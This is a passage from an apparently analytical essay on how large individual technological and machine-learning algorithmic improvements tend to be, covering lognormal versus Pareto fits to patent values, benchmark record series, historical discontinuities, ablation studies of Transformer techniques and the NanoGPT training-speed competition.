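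Patents have no equally clear bound. World wealth is far too high a limit for most of them, because a patent on a better hinge can't be worth more than the market for hinges, but nobody knows the right limit for an invention that creates a new market. Capping values at world wealth therefore proves that a mean exists but doesn't give a usable estimate of it. When an infinite mean can't be ruled out, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of the data, which don't require a mean. A prior for machine-learning improvements can similarly give the median and the chance of exceeding particular sizes, instead of an expected size.

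### How a lognormal imitates a low index

The case for an infinite mean also depends on the tail really being a power law. On logarithmic axes, a lognormal curve has a slope at each point of

φ(z) / [σ × (1 − Φ(z))]

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This slope plays the part of a local tail index. The table gives it for σ = 2.5, close to the value for the German patents, along with what the Hill estimator would return from a very large sample.

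| Part of the sample | Slope at the cut-off | Hill estimate above it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Top 5% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.35 | 1.44 |

Estimates of the tail exponent range from 0.67 to 0.96 for cut-offs between the top quarter and the top twentieth, similar to the range Silverberg and Verspagen found for financial returns. A lognormal always has a finite mean, so an estimate of 0.7 alone can't establish that the mean is infinite.

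The Harvard licences show this problem in real data. The share held by their top tenth corresponds to a lognormal with a σ of 2.3. Applied to the top quarter of that distribution, the Hill estimator would give a slope of 0.73, close to the 0.71 that Scherer and colleagues measured for the licences.

The choice of cut-off may also explain a disagreement about new drugs. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) finds Grabowski and Vernon's drug profits compatible with an index of about 2/3, while Scherer and colleagues got 1.22 and 1.36 from roughly the most valuable quarter of the drugs. The lower figure comes from data grouped into tenths, so the fit probably includes more of the body of the distribution, where the curve is flatter. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* notes a visible bend in the distribution of university royalties and calls the shape of the extreme tail "a delicate statistical problem".

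Errors in survey answers make a lognormal look even more like a Pareto with an infinite mean. Suppose true values are lognormal with a σ of 2, and respondents misjudge them by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5. The answers are then lognormal with a σ of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. The Hill estimator, applied to the top 5%, would give a tail index of 1.20 for the true values but 0.96 for the answers. Random errors of this kind wouldn't change the index of a true Pareto tail.

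### Lognormal or Pareto?

Harhoff and colleagues concluded that a lognormal fitted the German survey best, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen favoured a Pareto for the tail. Sanditov traces the disagreement to the cut-off, the value above which a patent counts as part of the tail. Harhoff and colleagues set it at 23,000 marks, far below the sample's average of several million. The bend in the data counts heavily against a Pareto over such a wide range. According to Sanditov, Silverberg and Verspagen found that the Pareto fits better than the lognormal if the cut-off is set correctly.

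Both findings could be correct, because a distribution with a lognormal body and a Pareto tail would produce both. But a lognormal can also look straight over a short stretch, so a rule for finding a straight section can identify one even when there is no power law.

A fairer test would fit both distributions to the same observations above the same cut-off, then repeat with higher cut-offs. As the cut-off rises, the Hill estimate should stay level under a Pareto, but under the lognormal in the table it should rise from 0.84 for the top tenth to 1.18 for the top hundredth. With 772 patents, the top hundredth contains only eight, so the standard error is about 0.4, which is larger than the expected rise. With 10,000 patents, the top hundredth contains 100 and the standard error falls to about 0.12, so the rise would be nearly three standard errors.

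Telling the two distributions apart would take roughly 10,000 individually valued patents, preferably with values taken from accounts rather than memory. Lifetime royalties pooled from many universities would be a good source. The PatVal survey had almost enough responses, and its steady index of 0.65 to 0.68 favours the Pareto, but its highest values are the least reliable.

The most valuable patents ever granted provide another test, because the lognormal and the Pareto predict very different values for them. Suppose the median patent is worth $100,000 and σ is 2.5. The lognormal then puts the one-in-a-million patent at about $14 billion. A Pareto that replaces the lognormal for the top 5% of patents, and matches its slope where they meet, puts it at about $3 trillion. Even with a median of $10,000, the Pareto's figure would be $300 billion. There are millions of patents, and it is hard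 to name one that was worth $300 billion to its owner. A Pareto index of around 0.8 may describe the patents in a survey, but it probably doesn't hold much further into the tail.

Even if the mean is finite, the average value of a company's 100 projects could be far from it. If values are lognormal with a σ of 2.5, the top 0.6 percent of cases account for half of the total value, and most portfolios of 100 projects would contain none of them. The standard error of a portfolio's average would be more than twice the true mean, and reducing it to a tenth of the mean would take about 52,000 projects.

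## Record improvements in measured technical performance

Engineers can measure many advances directly, by the temperature at which a material superconducts or the error rate of an image classifier, for example, instead of by monetary value or citations. These measurements don't depend on market size or anyone's memory, so they are more relevant than patent values to a prior on the sizes of machine-learning improvements.

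Most of the long series contain records, meaning attempts that beat every earlier attempt on the same measure. Researchers have learned a lot about how often records fall but much less about how much each one improves on the last, and a forecaster would like to know both.

### How often records fall

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, Formula 1 racing, programming contests and 385 AI benchmarks. Because the data include attempts that failed to set a record, Yin and Wang could count how many attempts each record took.

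The same patterns appeared in all nine domains. Waits between records were heavy-tailed, so most attempts fell within a few long stretches without progress. Records also clustered, so the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next one usually took. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than the logarithm of attempts, which is the rate expected if attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution.

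Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each scored between 0 and 1. Performance is a weighted sum of the scores. In radical attempts, the innovator draws new scores for every component. The other attempts are incremental. The innovator takes the best solution so far and redraws one component's score until it improves, then moves on to the next component. A fresh component is easy to improve, so one record tends to lead quickly to another.

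Suppose there have been n attempts so far, and q since the last record. The chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is then roughly

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/q)

where the first factor comes from radical attempts and the second from incremental ones. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of waiting at least another 100 is about 9 percent if the last record came 10 attempts ago, and 90 percent if it came 1,000 attempts ago.

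In the long run, the number of records in the model grows in proportion to n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts, for any mix of radical and incremental attempts that includes some incremental ones. Increasing the attempts from a thousand to a million would therefore multiply the number of records by about 500. The number would only double if attempts were independent draws, and would grow by a factor of 1,000 if each attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

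The evidence covers nine domains, but about 85 percent of the attempts come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The AI benchmarks average only 27 attempts each, too few to show much about long-run growth.

The model also predicts more records when competitors can see and refine the best solution. In a series of programming contests, periods when entrants could see each other's solutions produced about 2.3 times as many records as equally long periods when solutions were private. Publication rules therefore probably affect step sizes too, since rivals who copy each other can divide the same progress into many small records.

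Yin and Wang don't estimate the distribution of step sizes. Whether an attempt sets a record depends only on how it ranks against earlier attempts. If you replaced every score x with e^x, the records would occur at the same times, but the steps between them would have different sizes. The uniform scores in the model are a convenient assumption, as is the rule that radical attempts vary more than all the refinements combined.

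In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) compared 171 series containing 5,278 records and found that technology improved by a larger average percentage per record than sports or games. These averages don't show how the sizes of individual improvements were distributed.

### Annual data and apparent jumps

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured how much performance improved. They used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components, and studied 29 hand-picked capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they took the 99th percentile of the products released each year (or the 1st, where lower is better), and defined the frontier as the best such value up to that year.

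A year counts as an advance if the frontier improves by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.26. An episode is a run of one or more consecutive advance years. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. Across 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that the first step supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the log gain.

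Neither figure is evidence of a heavy tail, because steps of identical size would give almost the same figures. Suppose each year has an independent 22 percent chance of bringing an advance, and all advances are equally large. An episode lasts one year unless the next year also brings an advance, so 78 percent of episodes last one year. In a three-year window that begins with an advance, that first advance supplies all of the gain if no other follows, half if one does and a third if two do, which averages 80 percent.

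Varying the threshold gives a little more information about the size of advances. With thresholds between 1.12x and 2x, the share of one-year episodes stayed between 72.4 and 82.8 percent. At 2.5x, 18 episodes remained, all lasting one year. At the original threshold of 1.26x, 14 episodes lasted longer than a year and contained at least two advances each, so at least 77 advances in total exceeded 1.26x. At most 23 percent of those exceeded 2.5x. Many different distributions would fit these two points.

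Annual data can also turn smooth progress into a jump. If a capability improves by a steady 13 percent a year, no year passes the 1.26x threshold. But M'Hamdi and Jeong use only years with at least 40 usable product records. If one year has fewer, the next usable year shows two years of progress, or 1.28x, and counts as an isolated advance. A year of unusually weak products has a similar effect. The frontier can't fall, so it stays flat and then appears to jump when the products recover. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their method creates steps, and say that establishing punctuated equilibrium (long stability broken by brief bursts of change) would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

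They also tried to predict advances in a wider set of 204 capabilities. A simple model used four variables describing the frontier's own history, such as the time since the last advance. A larger model added 20 indicators of the surrounding products, including competition between manufacturers and the gap between the best products and typical ones. In tests on later years, the larger model did worse than the simple one in 15 years out of 19. Its chance of ranking a year with an advance above one without was 0.042 lower on average.

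The richer model was also overconfident. When it gave probabilities of 20 to 30 percent, averaging 24 percent, advances followed only 10.7 percent of the time. These product indicators did not help predict when a jump would come, though data on prices and sales might work better.

### Historical discontinuities

The researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, looked for much larger jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was:

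years ahead = (progress since the last data point / past progress per year) − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is more than 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

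The search found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten events, which include an Egyptian pyramid and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. The table shows five of the others.

| Event and measure | Years ahead of trend | Approximate improvement |
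|---|---|---|
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, superconducting temperature | 140 | 3x |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, speed | 351 | 4x |
| SS Great Eastern, ship weight | about 400 | 5x |
| Intercontinental missile, speed | about 500 | 35x |
| Nuclear weapons, energy per weight | about 7,000 | over 2,000x |

A jump's length in years depends on how fast the trend was moving before it, so this measure is a poor guide to the size of algorithmic improvements. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 3x a year, a sudden 100x gain is only about four years of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of about 59,000x. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in chess programs' ratings or from AlexNet, the neural network that made a major advance in image recognition in 2012, but these steps could still have been large.

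The choice of cases also affects how common discontinuities appear to be. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions, some through a public bounty, and favoured measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The blog post *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies chosen roughly at random and estimates that 8 to 24 percent had a big discontinuity.

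Some jumps depend on the curve researchers fitted to earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier growth in warship size better. Counts of books produced came at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so a noisy data point could easily land a century ahead of the fitted curve.

A real jump in one measure can also come from gradual progress in another. Aeroplanes got faster for years after 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, then added all those speed gains to the record at once.

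Other researchers are more sceptical of discontinuities. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that no known results show statistically reliable discontinuities in technical performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a historical search as evidence that large jumps are rare in highly optimised fields. It argues that if progress requires solving several subproblems, the unsolved ones limit what a breakthrough on any one can achieve. If the subproblems are substitutes, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, whose fluctuations tend to cancel out.

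But a sum of many contributions doesn't smooth out in this way if the contributions have a tail index below 1. Grace lists the distribution of step sizes as an open question and notes that a recognisable shape could help estimate the chance of rare large steps.

### The spread of step sizes

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, come closest to estimating that distribution. They started with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has much longer record series than machine learning. Their data cover 1,731 records in 25 categories, each a game with its own set of rules. They modelled the log gain g of the t-th improvement as

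ln g = a + b ln t + error

where a and b can differ between categories. For the first 50 records in each category, b averaged −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about a ninth as large as the first. The first typically cut the time by about 8 percent, and the 49th by about 0.2 percent. This is a power law in the order of the records, so −0.93 says nothing about the tail index of their sizes.

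The error term describes how much sizes vary around this trend. Erdil and Sevilla assume it is normally distributed and estimate a standard deviation of about 1.07. At a given point in a series, log gains are therefore lognormal with σ = 1.07, and the largest tenth of steps account for Φ(1.07 − 1.28), or about 42 percent, of the progress.

Pooling early and late records from all the categories raises σ to about 1.4 and the top tenth's share to about 56 percent, if the mixture is still roughly lognormal. Mixing scientific fields fattened the tail of the citation distribution in the same way. A forecast of the next record should use the narrower distribution and account for how many records have already been broken.

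Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to machine learning, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. Because these benchmarks report error rates, Erdil and Sevilla measured each improvement by the fall in the log odds of an error, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. The typical first improvement was 0.21, enough to cut an error rate of 20 percent to 16.8 percent. An improvement ten times as large would cut the same 20 percent to 2.9 percent.

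The standard deviation of the error term was again about 1.08. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one improvement in 50 should be ten times the recent size. About 2 percent of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4, roughly what they expected from normally distributed errors. With the same standard deviation, a step a hundred times the typical size would occur once in 100,000 improvements, but they fitted the model to only 967, too few to test this.

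Machine-learning steps also shrank over time, but more slowly, with a b of −0.57. Epoch AI, where Erdil and Sevilla did the work, says in its summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, that the evidence for power-law shrinkage on these benchmarks isn't definitive. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and a model with exponential shrinkage predicted the last one in each series almost as well as the power law did.

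The AI Impacts data provide a rough check on σ. Large, robust discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points and 16 percent of logarithmic progress, averaged across trends. In a lognormal distribution, the top 1.4 percent of cases account for the same share of the total if σ is about 1.2. The agreement may be partly luck, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked discontinuous and defined jumps in years rather than by size. Still, with the σ of 2.46 from the German patent survey, that share would be about 60 percent.

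Log gains therefore seem much less unequal than patent values, but the multipliers can still have a very fat tail. If log gains are exactly lognormal, the multipliers have an infinite mean for any σ above zero, because a lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The average multiplier depends heavily on whether the lognormal still fits extremely large gains, but this fit makes very little difference to the likely size of the next ordinary improvement.

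Converting benchmark steps into compute-equivalent gains requires knowing how error falls with compute. Suppose the odds of an error are proportional to compute raised to the power −c. A step of 0.21 in log odds then equals a compute-equivalent gain of about 2x if c is 0.3, and about 8x if c is 0.1. The log gain in compute is the benchmark step divided by c, so σ is unchanged if c is the same for every step. The benchmarks may therefore be a better guide to how unequal improvements are than to their typical size.

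Even σ may not describe algorithms alone, because a new benchmark record can come from a larger model or more training data. Records from the NanoGPT competition, in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, are closer to the quantity that a prior should describe.

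## Improvements to language-model training from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated, from the published results of hundreds of models, that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. Their estimate didn't show which changes were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues later trained models with and without well-known techniques from those years to measure their compute-equivalent gains.

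### Single changes in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues experimented on a modern Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Theirs had only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In these experiments, called ablations, they replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

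Most of the gains were below 2x. The largest of these, 1.87x, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each block of calculations instead of after it. AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), gained 1.67x over an older one. Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order, gained 1.44x over the original Transformer's method. SwiGLU, a newer version of a small function that the network applies throughout, gained 1.17x, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gained less than 1.05x. On a log scale, the 1.87x gain is about four times SwiGLU's.

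The papers that introduce a technique tend to report larger gains than later tests do. For rotary encoding, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) derived a gain of 1.7x from the original paper, while another group of researchers found only 1.1x to 1.3x. A data set built from original papers would therefore overstate the typical gain.

### Gains that don't multiply

When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the components together, the modern Transformer's advantage was only 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The modern Transformer's combined gain over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, was 7.9x, compared with 21.7x predicted the same way.

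When techniques depend on each other, measuring them separately can overstate their combined effect. Suppose two techniques do nothing alone but save a factor of two together. Removing either one loses the whole factor of two, so multiplying the separate measurements gives a factor of four. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one technique to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T did.

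The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. A comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7x for the same four changes, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55x. Sanderson and colleagues added techniques to an older baseline instead of removing them from a modern one, and found almost no shortfall. In a model of about 50 million parameters, three techniques together gained 3.48x, compared with 3.65x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In a model of about 110 million parameters, they gained 1.80x, compared with a predicted 1.92x.

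### Gains that grow with compute

Even with estimates from other papers for techniques they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76x at small scale, far short of 22,000x. They therefore tested whether gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for the modern one.

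To match a 2017-style Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The Transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain is about 6x in the small experiments, 77x at the compute of leading models in 2017, and 352x at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level for 2023.

The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured model size too heavily. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a better one along with a model called Chinchilla. Switching to the Chinchilla rule gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 compute levels.

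| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Log gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 1.31 | 16% |
| Changes treated as scale-independent | 2.6x | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes have a combined log gain of 7.17, and 7.17/8.12 is 88 percent.

These totals rest on a very long extrapolation. In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000x estimate, largely accepts the argument about scale but points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the largest models. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930x, about twice the current figure. They also varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction, keeping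 the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, and the Transformer's own gain from about 50x to 3,800x.

The 88 percent figure varies much less, only between about 85 and 91 percent over the same range, because a larger Transformer gain also raises the total. A more serious concern is that few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings for large ones might narrow the gap with Transformers. The gains in the scale-independent group may also depend on scale. If the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 persisted from 10¹⁵ operations to 2023 compute, it would roughly double the combined gain from the four Transformer changes.

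### Why an improvement has no single size

The ranking of improvements changes with compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule gains 1.01x at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.8x at 10²¹ and 7.3x at 10²³. The switch ranks below SwiGLU at 10¹⁹ operations, but at 2023 compute only the Transformer ranks above it. Only people who had been following the Kaplan rule benefited from the switch.

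Measured rates of progress also depend on the starting algorithm. Suppose developers add mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, to their Transformers, and then change nothing except the training compute, which they increase each year. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture of experts. Someone who saw only the 63 percent figure might infer a steady stream of new ideas.

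The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has this weakness, because it assumes the same gain at every level of compute.

Each entry in a data set of improvement sizes therefore needs a compute level and a starting algorithm. The Transformer's log gain would be 1.8 at the scale of the small experiments and 5.9 at 2023 compute. The choice of compute level alone could change how heavy-tailed the distribution appears.

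### Estimates for individual techniques

Sanderson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and then tested some of the techniques themselves. In the table, sparse attention and multi-query attention are versions of attention, the Transformer's way of relating each token to others, that use fewer computing resources. FlashAttention performs the ordinary attention calculation faster. Gundlach and colleagues' combined results imply the 6x figure for the Transformer.

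| Technique | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Sanderson and colleagues, from published results | Their test, 50M parameters | Their test, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 6x | 20–50x | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | 2x (from other papers) | 7–11x | – | – |
| Sparse attention | – | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | – | about 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
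| Rotary encoding | 1.44x | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation | – | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention | – | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |

The published results allow only rough comparisons. The 50x figure for the Transformer compares a single model with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models used together, which makes the older method look less efficient than it was. The 11x figure for mixture of experts compares the training times of two companies' models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways and were trained on different chips.

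Sanderson and colleagues interpret their tests as evidence that the two more efficient attention methods improve with scale. That evidence is weak because they tested only two model sizes and one of their reported gains is inconsistent with their other results. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 in the same number of steps that the baseline took to reach 3.542. By their definition, its gain should therefore be at least 1x, but they report 0.96x.

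*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to techniques that depend on large amounts of compute. The share is lower when measured in log gain. The paper's estimates from published results imply that the compute-dependent techniques (the Transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts) supply 86 to 89 percent of the total, and that rotary encoding and layer normalisation supply the rest. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 percent, though the two lists of techniques overlap only partly.

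The largest disagreement is over the gain from mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that a flat 2x is too low, citing one paper that found 7x at 10²² operations and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. If 7x is right for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' total rises to about 11,800x and the scale-dependent share rises to 97 percent, while the Transformer's share falls from 72 to 63 percent.

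### What companies count as an improvement

Leading AI companies test many more ideas than they publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. Measured by the logarithm of the gain, one 10x improvement equals nearly 13 improvements of 1.2x.

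Amodei gives no counts, but he guesses that total progress is about 4x a year, and at that rate a 10x gain equals 20 months of progress. If gains multiply fully, a company can therefore average at most one 10x improvement every 20 months, even if nothing else it finds has any effect.

His multipliers also cover more than compute-equivalent gain, because they include gains from running a model more efficiently on the same hardware. FlashAttention cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, a 1.5x speedup, but did not reduce the number of operations. Such techniques are common. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed almost no compute to develop, and several of those nine carry out the same calculation more efficiently.

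Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. For example, a company might use 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then drop to 40 percent after buying more chips, because a larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore 60 percent, they might call this a 1.5x improvement, but the company is using its chips no better than before, and its total compute already includes the new chips.

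Byrnes divides progress into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, which apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning have probably gained less than 10x since 2018.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, which have a ceiling because no chip can exceed full use.
- Better training data, including text generated by stronger models.
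- Changes such as training on human feedback, which add abilities that are hard to express as efficiency.

The 10x allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2x for techniques they left out. Byrnes checks the account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at one six-hundredth of the training cost. A plausible split of this 600x reduction is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from optimisations and 8x from data. But Byrnes chose these factors to show that the account could explain the reduction, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

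A commenter on the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only about six techniques, and listed many others from recent Chinese models. A co-author replied that these fell outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023. Still, the paper's list contains mostly famous techniques that developers adopted, so it leaves out failures and may miss a long tail of small improvements.

### Data and post-training

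Gundlach and colleagues did not test data quality. If the 22,000x estimate is right, their 3,360x leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If better data and other omitted changes account for all of that factor, the share due to the two scale-dependent changes falls from 88 to 72 percent.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly. They trained small models using combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, then compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest model design gave a 3.7x gain.

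They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains most of the variation in test scores. However, their compute figures suggest that the gains are not independent. Independent gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x, but changing both together gained 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Data gains may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

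The paper also omits post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute. If that is right, this recent change was larger than every change the paper covers except the Transformer.

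### Newer measurements of optimisers

Recent work on optimisers shows how hard it is to measure the gain from even one technique. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) collects published gains of 1.1x to 2x for Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW. One of the 2x results came from comparing Muon with AdamW at an unusually low learning rate. The log gain of a 2x improvement is about seven times that of a 1.1x improvement, so a badly tuned baseline can affect the measured gain more than the choice of technique does.

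Poor tuning can also make a gain seem to depend on scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4x for Muon and two similar optimisers in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers instead adjusted Muon's settings for model size by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at the largest size fell below 1.1x. Poor tuning could also have affected the LSTM results, though it would have to explain a far larger difference.

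Which optimiser is better also depends on how long the developer plans to train. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much data as Muon, and that this ratio changes little as training runs get longer. Another optimiser, ADANA, starts behind Muon but catches up in long runs.

Some developers now routinely measure how the gain from a change varies with model size. Reflection, the company behind the Beam language model, tests every proposed pretraining change on a series of model sizes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Public competitions such as NanoGPT instead fix the target and the hardware, so successive gains are easier to compare but are measured at only one scale.

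## The NanoGPT training-speed competition

Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the code behind every record is public. The target is a loss of 3.28 on a public collection of web text. It comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, reached that loss in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips.

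*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules and records. Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of text, so better data can't explain the gains. Because the loss varies from run to run, entrants must usually submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the first 77 records. Together, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x.

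The contest measures time, whereas compute-equivalent gain counts operations. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only about 1.1x from doing them faster. That estimate is rough. Three records changed only the software version or the numerical precision, and their speedups multiply to 1.18x. If 1.1x is right, other changes must have reduced the number of operations per second. The total speedup is therefore a decent stand-in for compute-equivalent gain, but the speedups from individual records are less reliable.

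### The size of the steps

The first record is the baseline, so 77 records make 76 steps. If all the steps were equal, each would be 31.5^(1/76), or a gain of about 4.6 percent. The real steps were very unequal. These are the eight largest, calculated from the published times:

| Record | Change | Minutes | Gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the network's design | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x | 0.383 |
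| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x | 0.360 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, longer context | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x | 0.359 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, two other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32x | 0.275 |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26x | 0.232 |
| 6 | Muon's calculations shared among the chips | 15.2 to 13.1 | 1.16x | 0.149 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 24.9 to 22.3 | 1.12x | 0.110 |
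| 15 | Rearranged embeddings, faster code | 4.41 to 3.95 | 1.12x | 0.110 |

The log gains of the largest tenth of steps add up to 1.98. The log gain of the whole contest is ln(45/1.43), or 3.45. Adding 0.03 brings the total to 3.48, because a change of rules and software made record 21 slower when the organisers retimed it. The largest tenth of steps therefore supplied 1.98/3.48, or 57 percent, of the progress.

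The median step is much smaller than the average. The median was about 3.4 percent for records 2 to 41, and the next 36 records averaged 1.4 percent each. If the sizes of those 36 steps were distributed like those of records 22 to 41, which had a similar average, the median of all 76 steps would be about 1.5 percent.

A lognormal distribution in which the top tenth holds 57 percent of the total has a σ of about 1.5. The first 40 steps have almost the same σ, 1.45, but most of that spread comes from mixing large early steps with small later ones. Within records 2 to 19, σ is 0.74, and within records 22 to 41 it is 0.83. Mixing early and late records had a similar effect in video-game speedruns.

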